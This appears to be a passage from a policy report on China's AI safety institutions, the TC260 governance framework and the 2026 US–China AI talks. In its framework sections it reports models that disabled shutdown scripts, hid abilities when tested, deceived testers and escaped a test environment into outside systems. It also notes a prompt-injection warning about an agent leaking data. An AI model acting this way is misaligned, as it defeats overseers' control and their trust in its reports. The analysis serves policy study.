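Concordia AI reports on people whose cooperation it needs. It holds its largest public event at a conference that the central government backs, and its guests include the heads of laboratories and institutes that it covers. In 2024 it was also deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance, which four government departments oversee. That year's *State of AI Safety in China* called the committee the alliance's most active on frontier safety. That judgement may be right, since the report also acknowledged that the committee's benchmark focused more on content and data security than on frontier safety. However, the report disclosed Concordia AI's own role only near the end.

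The risk platform creates a more direct conflict of interest if a consulting client also makes one of the models on it, because Concordia AI then has a financial reason to be lenient. The 2024 disclosure does not name the clients, so readers cannot tell whether any of them do.

In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an opinion article for TIME, Tse argues against the claim that Americans need not bother with AI safety because China does not care about it. The article is open advocacy, but it also gives him an interest in finding evidence of Chinese concern.

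Concordia AI has nevertheless published a good deal that weakens his case. In 2024 it found that China's top leaders were promoting AI "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". Its 2025 *World AI Conference Recap* described the details and timelines of China's proposed cooperation organisation as vague. That autumn, AI Safety in China reported that the new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements. On Concordia AI's platform, leading Chinese models received worse risk scores than their American rivals. An organisation that mainly aimed to flatter Beijing or Chinese companies would have left these findings out.

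Concordia AI's closeness to Chinese institutions is also much of the reason foreigners listen to it. Someone who never met the people at CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be freer to criticise them but would know less about how they work. The greater danger is that Concordia AI quietly avoids subjects that could jeopardise its access. Readers can check what it reports, because its paper database is public and most of its newsletter summarises published documents. They are much less likely to notice what it leaves out unless someone like Ding happens to read the same material.

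## State think tanks and standards bodies

Much of what Concordia AI reports to foreigners comes from a few state bodies that answer to higher authorities but are not ministries themselves. They write standards and risk reports, test products and warn the public. They cannot make law, and the authorities above them decide how much to enforce.

| Body | Whom it answers to | Whom it meets abroad |
|---|---|---|
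| CAICT, a think tank and product tester | The industry ministry | AI safety researchers and companies, partly through CnAISDA |
| AI Industry Alliance | CAICT runs it and four government departments oversee it | Few foreigners; its members are mostly Chinese companies |
| TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | The national standards body, with guidance from the CAC | Foreign standards experts |
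| CNCERT, the emergency response centre for computer networks | The CAC | Other countries' emergency response teams |
| CICIR, a foreign policy and security think tank | The Ministry of State Security | Security scholars and former officials |
| World Internet Conference | The CAC, which organises it | UN agencies, foreign academics and technology companies |

CNCERT mostly treats AI as a practical security problem. In March 2026 it warned about OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in China, because hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on the warning more than 100,000 times, according to AI Safety in China.

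The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is in a much more delicate position because its parent ministry is China's civilian intelligence service. Its scholars began discussing cybersecurity with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, in 2009, and CICIR has published an essay on the official US–China AI talks of 2026. Foreigners should assume that the ministry will hear what they tell CICIR. This calls for care, but it is also a reason to meet with CICIR, since few other Chinese institutions can pass messages to the security services.

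The World Internet Conference is harder to classify because it is close to the CAC but has also been an international organisation, with headquarters in Beijing, since July 2022. Its founders, by its own account, include CNCERT, Alibaba, Tencent and GSMA, a global association of mobile phone operators.

Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the conference's November 2025 report on AI safety, and about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. They pointed out that few countries take part in cross-border testing of frontier models. They wanted the UN to bring in more countries, with shared testing tools and early warnings, and proposed joint restrictions on AI in sensitive work on missiles and weapons of mass destruction. In March 2026 more than 50 experts, including people from the OECD, UNESCO, CAICT, Huawei and MiniMax, discussed a follow-up report, which the conference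 planned to release at its summit in Wuzhen that year. The project gives foreign scientists a possible route to China's main AI regulator that the IDAIS meetings do not offer.

### Loss of control in three versions of a framework

TC260 has issued a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during the CAC's cybersecurity week. The framework categorizes AI risks and suggests responses. All three versions include loss of control, which the first treats as a remote possibility, while the latest describes related behavior that models already show.

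| | Version 1.0 (9 September 2024) | Version 2.0 (15 September 2025) | Version 3.0 (14 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | An extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control | A governing principle; people keep the final decision and can stop a system in an emergency | The same principle, applied to AI agents, with examples of models that resisted shutdown or deceived testers |
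| Risk levels | No grading system | Grading by the AI's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of use | The same three factors, with responses to match the level |
| Drafters | TC260, with input from the AI community | CNCERT organised research institutes, AI specialists and companies | TC260 organised two bodies close to the CAC, along with research institutes and companies |
| Legal force | None by itself | None by itself | None by itself |

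TC260 wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. It also supplied an English text, which was circulated by SESEC, the European standards bodies' office in China. Geopolitechs describes this version as something like a declaration of goals. The framework's scenario of a self-aware AI gave developers little practical guidance, because there is no agreed test for self-awareness.

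Version 2.0 was more practical. TC260 added an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control, and it suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The legal scholar Hong Yanqing, quoted in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), considered the attention to existential risk one of the most important changes. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. The commentary, which the CAC chose to publish, also mentions humanity's long-term survival.

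TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer relies on the idea of a self-aware machine to explain the danger. It lists what a model might do simply to finish a task: take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

TC260 also describes cases from industry reports in which models altered or disabled the script that was supposed to shut them down. Some models detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Others broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and got into real systems outside it.

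TC260 doesn't name the models, but the last case sounds like one Zheng Youde (2026) described that month in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. In that case, agents escaped during an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If this is the same case, some of the evidence in the Chinese framework comes from an American company's tests.

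The drafters also reclassified this behaviour. They still list escape from human control among the "derivative" risks, along with AI's effects on society and ethics. But they now class deceiving testers and refusing instructions as flaws in the model itself, along with false answers and weak safeguards. This is useful because a developer can test a model for flaws, and a regulator can ask to see the results.

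In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control. Elsewhere it calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks.

*Anquan* still carries its older meanings as well. In the same document, TC260 lists as dangers both illegal content and the export controls that "certain countries" use to cut off chips and software. It also calls innovation the first priority. Sheehan and Singer observed in 2025 that control of politically sensitive content had been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and they did not expect this to change. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, however, argues that in 2026 China turned from regulating the content AI produces to regulating its actions, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with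 US AI safety fears?* (2026).

### How the risk levels work

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the grading principles among the main additions to the second version. Regulators are supposed to adapt these principles to their own industries. An AI system that helps run a power grid would presumably rank above one that recommends films, even if both used the same model, because its mistakes would do more harm.

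The method is better suited to assessing ordinary products than the risk of losing control of a model. A new model that only its developer can use has no customers and perhaps no assigned purpose, so it could rank low on scale and use. Yet the escapes that TC260 describes happened during testing. Such a model would rank high only on the intelligence factor, and a regulator would have to give that factor a lot of weight.

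The grades also have no legal effect until a regulator adopts them or a standard incorporates them. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. It still listed risk grading among its priorities the following April.

### From guidance to rules

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. A company that ignores it may therefore have more difficulty in its dealings with the CAC.

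TC260 can also turn parts of the framework into standards. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft list of the standards needed to put the framework into practice. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer take this record as evidence that the framework is mainly for Chinese regulators and developers, despite its official English translation.

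Labelling is a relatively easy subject for standards, because companies know how to do it and officials can check whether they have. Standards have made less progress on loss of control. TC260's technical document of February 2024 warned about deception and self-replication, but the national standard based on it left those warnings out. The warnings in version 3.0 could be dropped in the same way.

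The list of drafters gives some reason to expect more. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of them, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technical support. Their staff work closely with the regulator that would enforce a standard. Version 2.0 drew on a broad group that included leading laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei, so its ideas did not come only from officials.

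### Why CAICT gave loss of control a lower priority

CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025, two months after version 2.0 of the framework. Its four authors came from CAICT, the AI Industry Alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry, according to ChinAI.

CAICT gave loss of control medium to low priority. It ranked each risk by how severe the harm would be, how likely it was, and how mature the technology that would cause it was. Serious harm that was already occurring got high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries got medium priority because they were common but less serious. Loss of control over AGI would be extremely serious, but CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature.

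This is a sensible way to decide what inspectors should check this year, but it works less well for a danger that takes years to prepare for. Likelihood and maturity both depend largely on how soon the danger might arrive, so the method marks down a distant catastrophe twice for the same reason. CAICT partly corrected for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

CAICT also had better evidence for near-term dangers. It had tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. AI Safety in China reported that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. CAICT had no comparable figure for loss of control, and an agency that ranks risks by what it can measure will tend to put cyberattacks first.

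Version 3.0 of TC260's framework described models that had already evaded human intervention, ten months after CAICT called loss of control unlikely in the near term. This makes CAICT's low estimate harder to defend, although the two bodies do not strictly contradict each other, because an agent that escapes from a test is not an AGI.

The first version of CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, in April 2024, covered whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. A year later CAICT published results only on hallucinations, false statements that models make up. In February 2026 it released a second version that includes deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. But the tests it announced for the first half of that year covered only part of this list, and the first results were about agents that run on phones and other personal devices.

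### The promises of seventeen companies

CAICT also tries to influence companies directly. In December 2024 it announced that 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed AI Safety Commitments through the AI Industry Alliance. The companies promised to attack their own models to find severe threats. They also made promises about safety staff, data security, the protection of computing infrastructure, transparency and research on frontier risks.

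The text closely resembles *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of commitments that developers from several countries had made seven months earlier and the British government published. The organisers had approached Chinese companies before Seoul, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but few joined. Zhipu AI, now Z.AI, signed at the start, and MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.ai followed in February 2025. The domestic version let other Chinese companies make similar commitments without joining a list that the British and South Korean governments had created.

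Each Seoul signatory also made a more exacting promise to publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess risks and in what circumstances it might not release a model. Outsiders can check that such a document exists much more easily than they can check whether a company has attacked its own model thoroughly, because most of that work happens in private.

There is very little public evidence on compliance, and neither CAICT nor the alliance appears to have published an assessment of which companies kept their promises. CAICT's coding tests included models from DeepSeek and Alibaba almost a year after the companies signed. The poor results suggest that signing had not led to strong safeguards, but they do not prove that any company broke a promise, because a company can test a model, find a weakness and release it anyway.

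Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.ai each made the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, but none of them is on METR's list of developers with published policies.

The alliance has collected more signatures. AI Frontiers found that the version of the commitments CAICT presented at WAIC in July 2025 put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation. In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents. CAICT is well placed to find out whether the commitments have any effect, because it manages them and also tests the signatories' models. It could publish the results under the companies' names, but it usually anonymizes them.

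### Zhou Bowen's standards group

On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, known as WG9. AI had previously shared a group with other new technologies, such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory is the chairman, and the four vice-chairs come from organisations with very different concerns:

- Zhang Zhen works for CNCERT, which responds to cyberattacks.
- Wei Kai works for CAICT and argued for outside testers at Concordia AI's 2024 forum.
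- Sheng Xiaobao comes from the police ministry's Third Research Institute.
- Hou Yuanwei comes from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western security researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security.

A scientist who wants tests for catastrophic risk therefore leads the group, but he has to work with people whose employers deal with crime, hacking and state security. This could slow him down, though it could also help, because a standard that these four have accepted is less likely to meet resistance from their ministries.

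TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and model safeguards, both of which bear on loss of control, as well as personal data and chatbots that imitate people. Loss of control is not itself a listed priority.

At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for China to anticipate frontier risks and to explore whether countries could recognise each other's test results. Governments already do this with some electrical and telecoms equipment. An approved laboratory in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's rules, and the importing country accepts the result without retesting. The two countries can keep different rules, as long as each trusts the other's laboratories to apply them.

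AI would first require a common way of running each test. The Shanghai laboratory's own work showed that a model's score depends on how hard the testers try to get its best performance. Because developers can change a model at any time, officials would also need to know that the model on sale is the one the laboratory tested. Each side would need a way to inspect the other's laboratories.

China is still building a domestic system for testing AI safety. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of checks, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technical support centre said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find corrupted training data and back doors in open-source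 components, and to measure the strength of safeguards. A foreign government is unlikely to accept results from a system that the CAC's own staff consider incomplete.

Another obstacle is that Chinese and foreign tests measure different things. CAICT noted in its 2025 report that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. If a model passes a Chinese test, a British official might therefore learn mainly that it avoids forbidden political topics. Zhou's proposal could work only for tests that measure risks, such as a model's ability to plan a cyberattack, separately from compliance with Chinese rules.

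Zheng Youde supports cooperation with the United States on AI risks but would exclude model weights, trade secrets and sensitive training data. American officials would probably insist on similar limits, and might object to sharing details of a dangerous test with a group whose vice-chairs include people from the Chinese security apparatus. Open-weight models partly avoid these limits, since a foreign laboratory can download the model and repeat the test.

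In version 3.0, TC260 lists models that recognise a test and hide their abilities as one of the new challenges. Two countries could run the same test on such a model, get the same reassuring score and both underestimate what it can do.

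## Chinese experts and the official US–China talks of 2026

Chinese and American experts can compare testing methods privately, but only their governments can promise to warn each other when a model gets out of control. After the Geneva meeting of May 2024, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for more than two years, while scholars from institutes such as CISS kept meeting Americans. When the presidents agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks, several of these scholars published advice on what to discuss.

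### From Beijing to Washington

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but did not name any subjects. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrow aim of stopping powerful models from reaching non-state actors. The Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had sounded more open before the summit, urging both countries to "check brakes before setting off". AI Safety in China reported that Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

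The official talks took four months to begin. On 7 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to Xinhua. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a channel for AI concerns in New York on 20 September, as eNCA reported in *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

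The Chinese foreign ministry, which normally represents China in AI talks, does not seem to have been in charge of the new dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to the news site Wallstreetcn.

By then Xi had made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments had committed to holding a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and setting up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

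*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. The White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November 2026".

"Super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, whereas the scientists who called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025 meant machines far more capable than people. When an American official reports that the presidents talked about SI, this does not necessarily mean they discussed the dangers of such machines.

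### Did the November round take place?

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that a separate round had taken place or been cancelled. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not set a separate date. They may have met without announcing it.

The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a meeting that lasted about an hour. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on the subject, which reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that it would be good to have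 "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi had not defined them.

Washington might count this conversation as the exchange it had promised "by November". Bessent had said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents spoke for an hour and also had trade, Taiwan and Iran on the agenda, so they had little time for that kind of work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

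### What the Chinese experts proposed

Xiao Qian of CISS published her first proposals on 12 May, a day before Trump's visit began. She thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic and wanted the governments to choose narrow problems that clearly threatened both countries. She gave a fuller version on 3 September in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), which borrows its three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report:

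- **Misuse by non-state actors.** Xiao considers this the best place to start. The governments could agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.
- **Malfunctions.** A joint technical group could meet regularly to compare tests, incident reports and release practices.
- **Risks to society.** Protecting children and helping workers whose jobs change are the least politically sensitive subjects, so the two countries could show goodwill there most easily.

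Xiao argues that an incident channel could keep accidents from turning into crises. If one country's AI system malfunctions and disrupts a computer network in the other, officials there may have little time to find out whether it was an attack, and they may retaliate if they distrust the country it came from. A quick, credible message could prevent that. She would begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, because neither government yet has enough AI expertise of its own to run something more elaborate.

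Xiao also asked the governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and to let scientists meet without fearing for their careers or future travel. She criticised Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

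Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the 2024 agreement that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. He proposed extending it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and bringing it into the UN. He also wanted more detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks. A general promise of human control does not specify which tasks a machine may perform before a person decides. Sun thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communication systems was unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on red lines for its use.

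Cai Cuihong, who studies AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, was more concerned with the terms of cooperation. She observed that when each country seeks security through technological advantage, both can become less secure. Her first principle was reciprocity. China could exchange incident reports and testing methods, but it would not be "folded passively into" review systems that the United States had designed alone.

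Her second principle was to limit the scope to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. She warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Her third principle was openness to developing countries, so that AI governance would not be limited to a few powers.

CICIR, the think tank under the Ministry of State Security, published its essay on 13 May. It argued that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective system of governance. Like Xiao, it drew on the International AI Safety Report.

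### Comparing the proposals with the results

| Proposal | What the governments agreed or said by early December | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao: communicate about AI incidents, starting with emergency contact points | Both agreed to set up an incident channel | Close, with the details missing |
| Xiao: exchange methods for testing AI safety | Bessent expected this; China's public summary did not list it | Uncertain |
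| Sun: extend the nuclear understanding to more countries and add detailed rules | Bessent reported a broader principle on human involvement in military decisions | Related, but different |
| Cai: reciprocal exchange on a limited set of risks, open to developing countries | A dialogue between two countries on "risks and benefits", with no published list of subjects | Partly |
| CICIR: lead the world towards a system of governance | Xi called for coordination between the two countries; Trump opposed global rules | Not close |

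The incident channel is the nearest match, but the public statements do not say who will staff it, what counts as an incident or what happens after an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

An OpenAI agent's escape into Hugging Face's systems shows why the definition is hard to write. Both companies were based in the United States and the agent was not attacking China, but Xiao notes that an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it. Chinese officials would presumably want to know about such an escape, since a similar agent might enter a Chinese network, but American officials might consider it a private matter between two companies. The published agreement does not settle the question.

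The military principle is also unclear. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by SI, but also that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne carries both remarks. The first would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Neither includes the operational detail that Sun wanted. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, so China has not publicly confirmed Bessent's version on this point.

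The talks also took place in conditions that Xiao and Cai had warned against. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The same day, Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI when asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, China News Service reported. Her reply resembles Cai's third principle, but Chinese diplomats have long used such language, so Cai may have been putting an official position into academic terms.

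### The dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the development of frontier AI. China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as fearmongering. A slowdown would have required far more of both countries than the official talks did. Each would have had to trust or verify that the other's companies had complied, while an incident channel lets both keep building as fast as they like.

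Beijing had strategic reasons to be suspicious. If both countries slowed down while American companies were ahead and American controls limited China's chip supply, the agreement might preserve the American lead. Answering this objection would require explaining how the limits treated both countries fairly. Calling the proposal fearmongering does not address that issue, and it casts doubt on the warning itself.

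The ministry's reply also contrasted with how some Chinese experts discussed warnings from American companies. In her essay that month, Xiao quoted a call by Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, for "urgent action" on possible risks from AGI. She presented it as an encouraging sign that people in both countries were starting to agree about safety. However, she did not propose a slowdown and was not responding to Amodei.

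Official media also treated loss of control as a real problem. In early October, the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on what the November talks might cover. It proposed that the two countries decide which model behaviour counted as a serious loss of control and how quickly each should report a model's escape. A government can prepare for such an accident while refusing to slow the work that might cause it.

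The scientists who had signed earlier warnings were in a difficult position. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan had all supported the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until researchers could make it safe. That call is closer in spirit to Amodei's proposal than to the ministry's reply. But someone can support a ban on superintelligence without wanting to slow all frontier development, or support a slowdown in principle but reject an American company's terms.

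Their earlier signatures therefore do not show how they would have responded to Amodei, and neither does their silence. A scientist who made no comment might have agreed with the ministry, disliked the proposal for another reason, or decided that contradicting a government spokesperson was too risky. The ministry's response was discouraging, but it did not necessarily reflect the views of Chinese scientists. The difference matters to American developers, some of whom wanted to know that autumn whether China would slow down if the United States did.

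The American government was no more willing to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Even if every Chinese signatory had publicly backed Amodei, a joint slowdown would still have had neither president's support.

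### Did the experts shape the talks?

Experts may have supplied ideas and vocabulary while officials decided what to discuss, but the evidence for the officials' role is much stronger. Officials put the first talks under a trade mechanism, kept the new dialogue bilateral and left its subjects vague. They also chose much of the vocabulary. No Chinese expert asked for an "SI Dialogue", and the phrase "human control" had been part of official Chinese principles since 2021.

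The main evidence that experts influenced the talks is the incident channel. Xiao publicly proposed one four months before the governments agreed to it, and Cai's list included incident reporting and crisis communication. Yuyuan Tantian also said it had spoken to leading Track II participants and people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. Its questions about grading risks and reporting incidents closely resemble Xiao's suggestions, so the experts' ideas were at least circulating among people close to the talks.

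Officials could have found the same idea elsewhere, however. The United States and the Soviet Union set up crisis contacts during the Cold War, and TC260's 2025 emergency guidelines already covered incident reporting within China. No public record shows that a negotiator took the idea for the channel from Xiao or anyone else.

Chinese experts also had direct access to at most one of the two governments. Xiao could advise Beijing to publish an agenda, but she had no comparable way to persuade Washington to delay chip restrictions. The Americans could have kept even a very influential Chinese adviser's proposal out of the final agreement, so the comparison in the table may understate the experts' influence in Beijing.

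Experts may have more to contribute to the unfinished details. Trade officials can promise to report serious incidents, but they will probably need people who test models to decide whether these include deception during a test or only a model's escape into an outside network. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Members of CnAISDA and TC260's new working group could help prepare such exchanges on the Chinese side if the officials in charge ask them to.

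## Where scientists and official policy agree and differ

Chinese scientists and official policy now agree much more about the danger of AI than about what to do about it. In September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed a proposal to slow AI development. Two months later the Communist Party's main theory journal published a warning that AI might threaten human survival. Scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi have given that warning for years, but they have also called for a halt to the most dangerous work.

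### The official texts

China has no single official statement on the risks of advanced AI. Six texts come closest, listed here roughly from most to least authoritative:

- Xi Jinping's WAIC speech of July 2026. All officials have to follow Xi's direction, and the full text is public. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS notes that outsiders had seen only summaries of his richest earlier speeches on AI.
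- The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Xi proposed it himself and still cites it, but it sets no binding rules.
- The agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. The founding members signed it in July 2026, though Thome found that little was known about the organisation.
- State Security Minister Chen Yixin's essay of September 2026. Chen speaks for one powerful ministry, which gains influence if leaders see AI as a security problem.
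- The November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the theory journal. Its editors are unlikely to contradict the leadership, but jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a policy shift.
- The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. Concordia AI points out that WAIC issued it, not the central government directly, and that no agency is publicly responsible for carrying it out.

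| Issue | Scientists and scholars | Official texts | Closer since 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from control, or human extinction | Yao and Zeng consider both possible | Xi wants to prevent loss of control; *Qiushi* adds a threat to human survival | Yes, a good deal |
| Registration, audits and red lines | Register powerful models, audit developers, shut down systems that cross a red line | Laws, monitoring and early warning; red lines without stated thresholds | Partly |
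| Slowing or banning some work | At least five prominent figures backed a conditional ban on superintelligence | Govern AI while developing it | No |
| Open-weight release | Fu Ying favours it; some legal scholars want limits for the most capable models | Xi encourages it but also demands security | Both are moving towards conditions |
| Venue | Xue Lan and Zeng favour the UN; Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin work mostly through small expert groups | The UN and the new organisation | Already close in 2023 |
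| American chip controls | Fu and other policy scholars blame Washington; joint scientific statements do not | Objections to export controls, usually without naming the United States | No |

### Human survival

In 2023 Zeng warned the UN Security Council about human extinction, but China's ambassador did not. By July 2026 Xi was calling for AI to be "always under human control" and for better measures against loss of control, though he did not mention extinction (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks. Arcesati thinks this could mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves, but she finds it unclear whether China's leaders share foreign researchers' concern about alignment.

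The *Qiushi* essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), is more explicit. In it, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

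The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. The essay first covers deepfakes of politicians, AI-aided attacks on water and power systems, and algorithms that could escalate a war, and it follows the warning with a longer passage on poor countries' lack of computing power. But Qing Yuan presents the warning as more alarming than the dangers before it, and *Qiushi*'s website ran the passage again on 27 November. That makes it less likely that an editor let the sentence through by accident.

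Scientists and officials still seem to differ on urgency. Yao has said that people will be eliminated if they do nothing, but no Chinese leader has publicly said anything similar.

### Rules without a slowdown

Officials have accepted the general case for rules on advanced AI. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Under the guidelines, developers have to get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, stopping it and recovering from the damage, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions.

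The scientists who signed the IDAIS statements wanted more than China's current rules require. China's existing registration covers only services for the public, but the first IDAIS statement would base registration on a model's abilities, so it would also cover powerful models that a company used only internally. The signatories also wanted outside audits, whereas Chinese standards merely allow developers to commission outside assessments. Under the current rules, only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year, according to a Concordia AI finding cited in a Jewish World Review column.

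Both sides use the term "red line", but only the scientists have said much about what it forbids. Their red lines forbid, for example, an AI system copying itself without human approval. The last part of Qing Yuan's essay, which *Qiushi*'s website also ran separately, calls for red lines that nobody may cross but gives no example, so a developer could agree with the whole passage without changing anything. The passage also asks for reasonable room for industry to experiment and objects to imposing one model of regulation on every country.

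The Action Plan is more practical. It proposes shared platforms for safety tests that countries would recognise, a global system for exchanging information about threats, and more research on how models work internally. These proposals are close to what Zhou Bowen and other scientists want, but they still need an agency to carry them out.

Scientists and official policy differ most clearly on whether to slow AI development. On 24 July 2026 *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong discussed the Hugging Face incident and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI gets completely out of control, but concluded that people should never respond by refusing to develop AI and should speed up governance during development. Zhong also criticised Europe for regulating too strictly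 and the United States for leaving too much to the market.

This position is coherent if governance can keep up. But Qing Yuan admits that it has not, because a global technical standard can take years to negotiate while the technology changes constantly. The scientists who backed a ban on superintelligence would address this by making developers wait. Officials have not explained what they would do if safety research fell too far behind. Zhou Hui's proposed "safety valve" for suspending dangerous work would fill this gap, but no official text listed here takes it up.

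### Open-weight models

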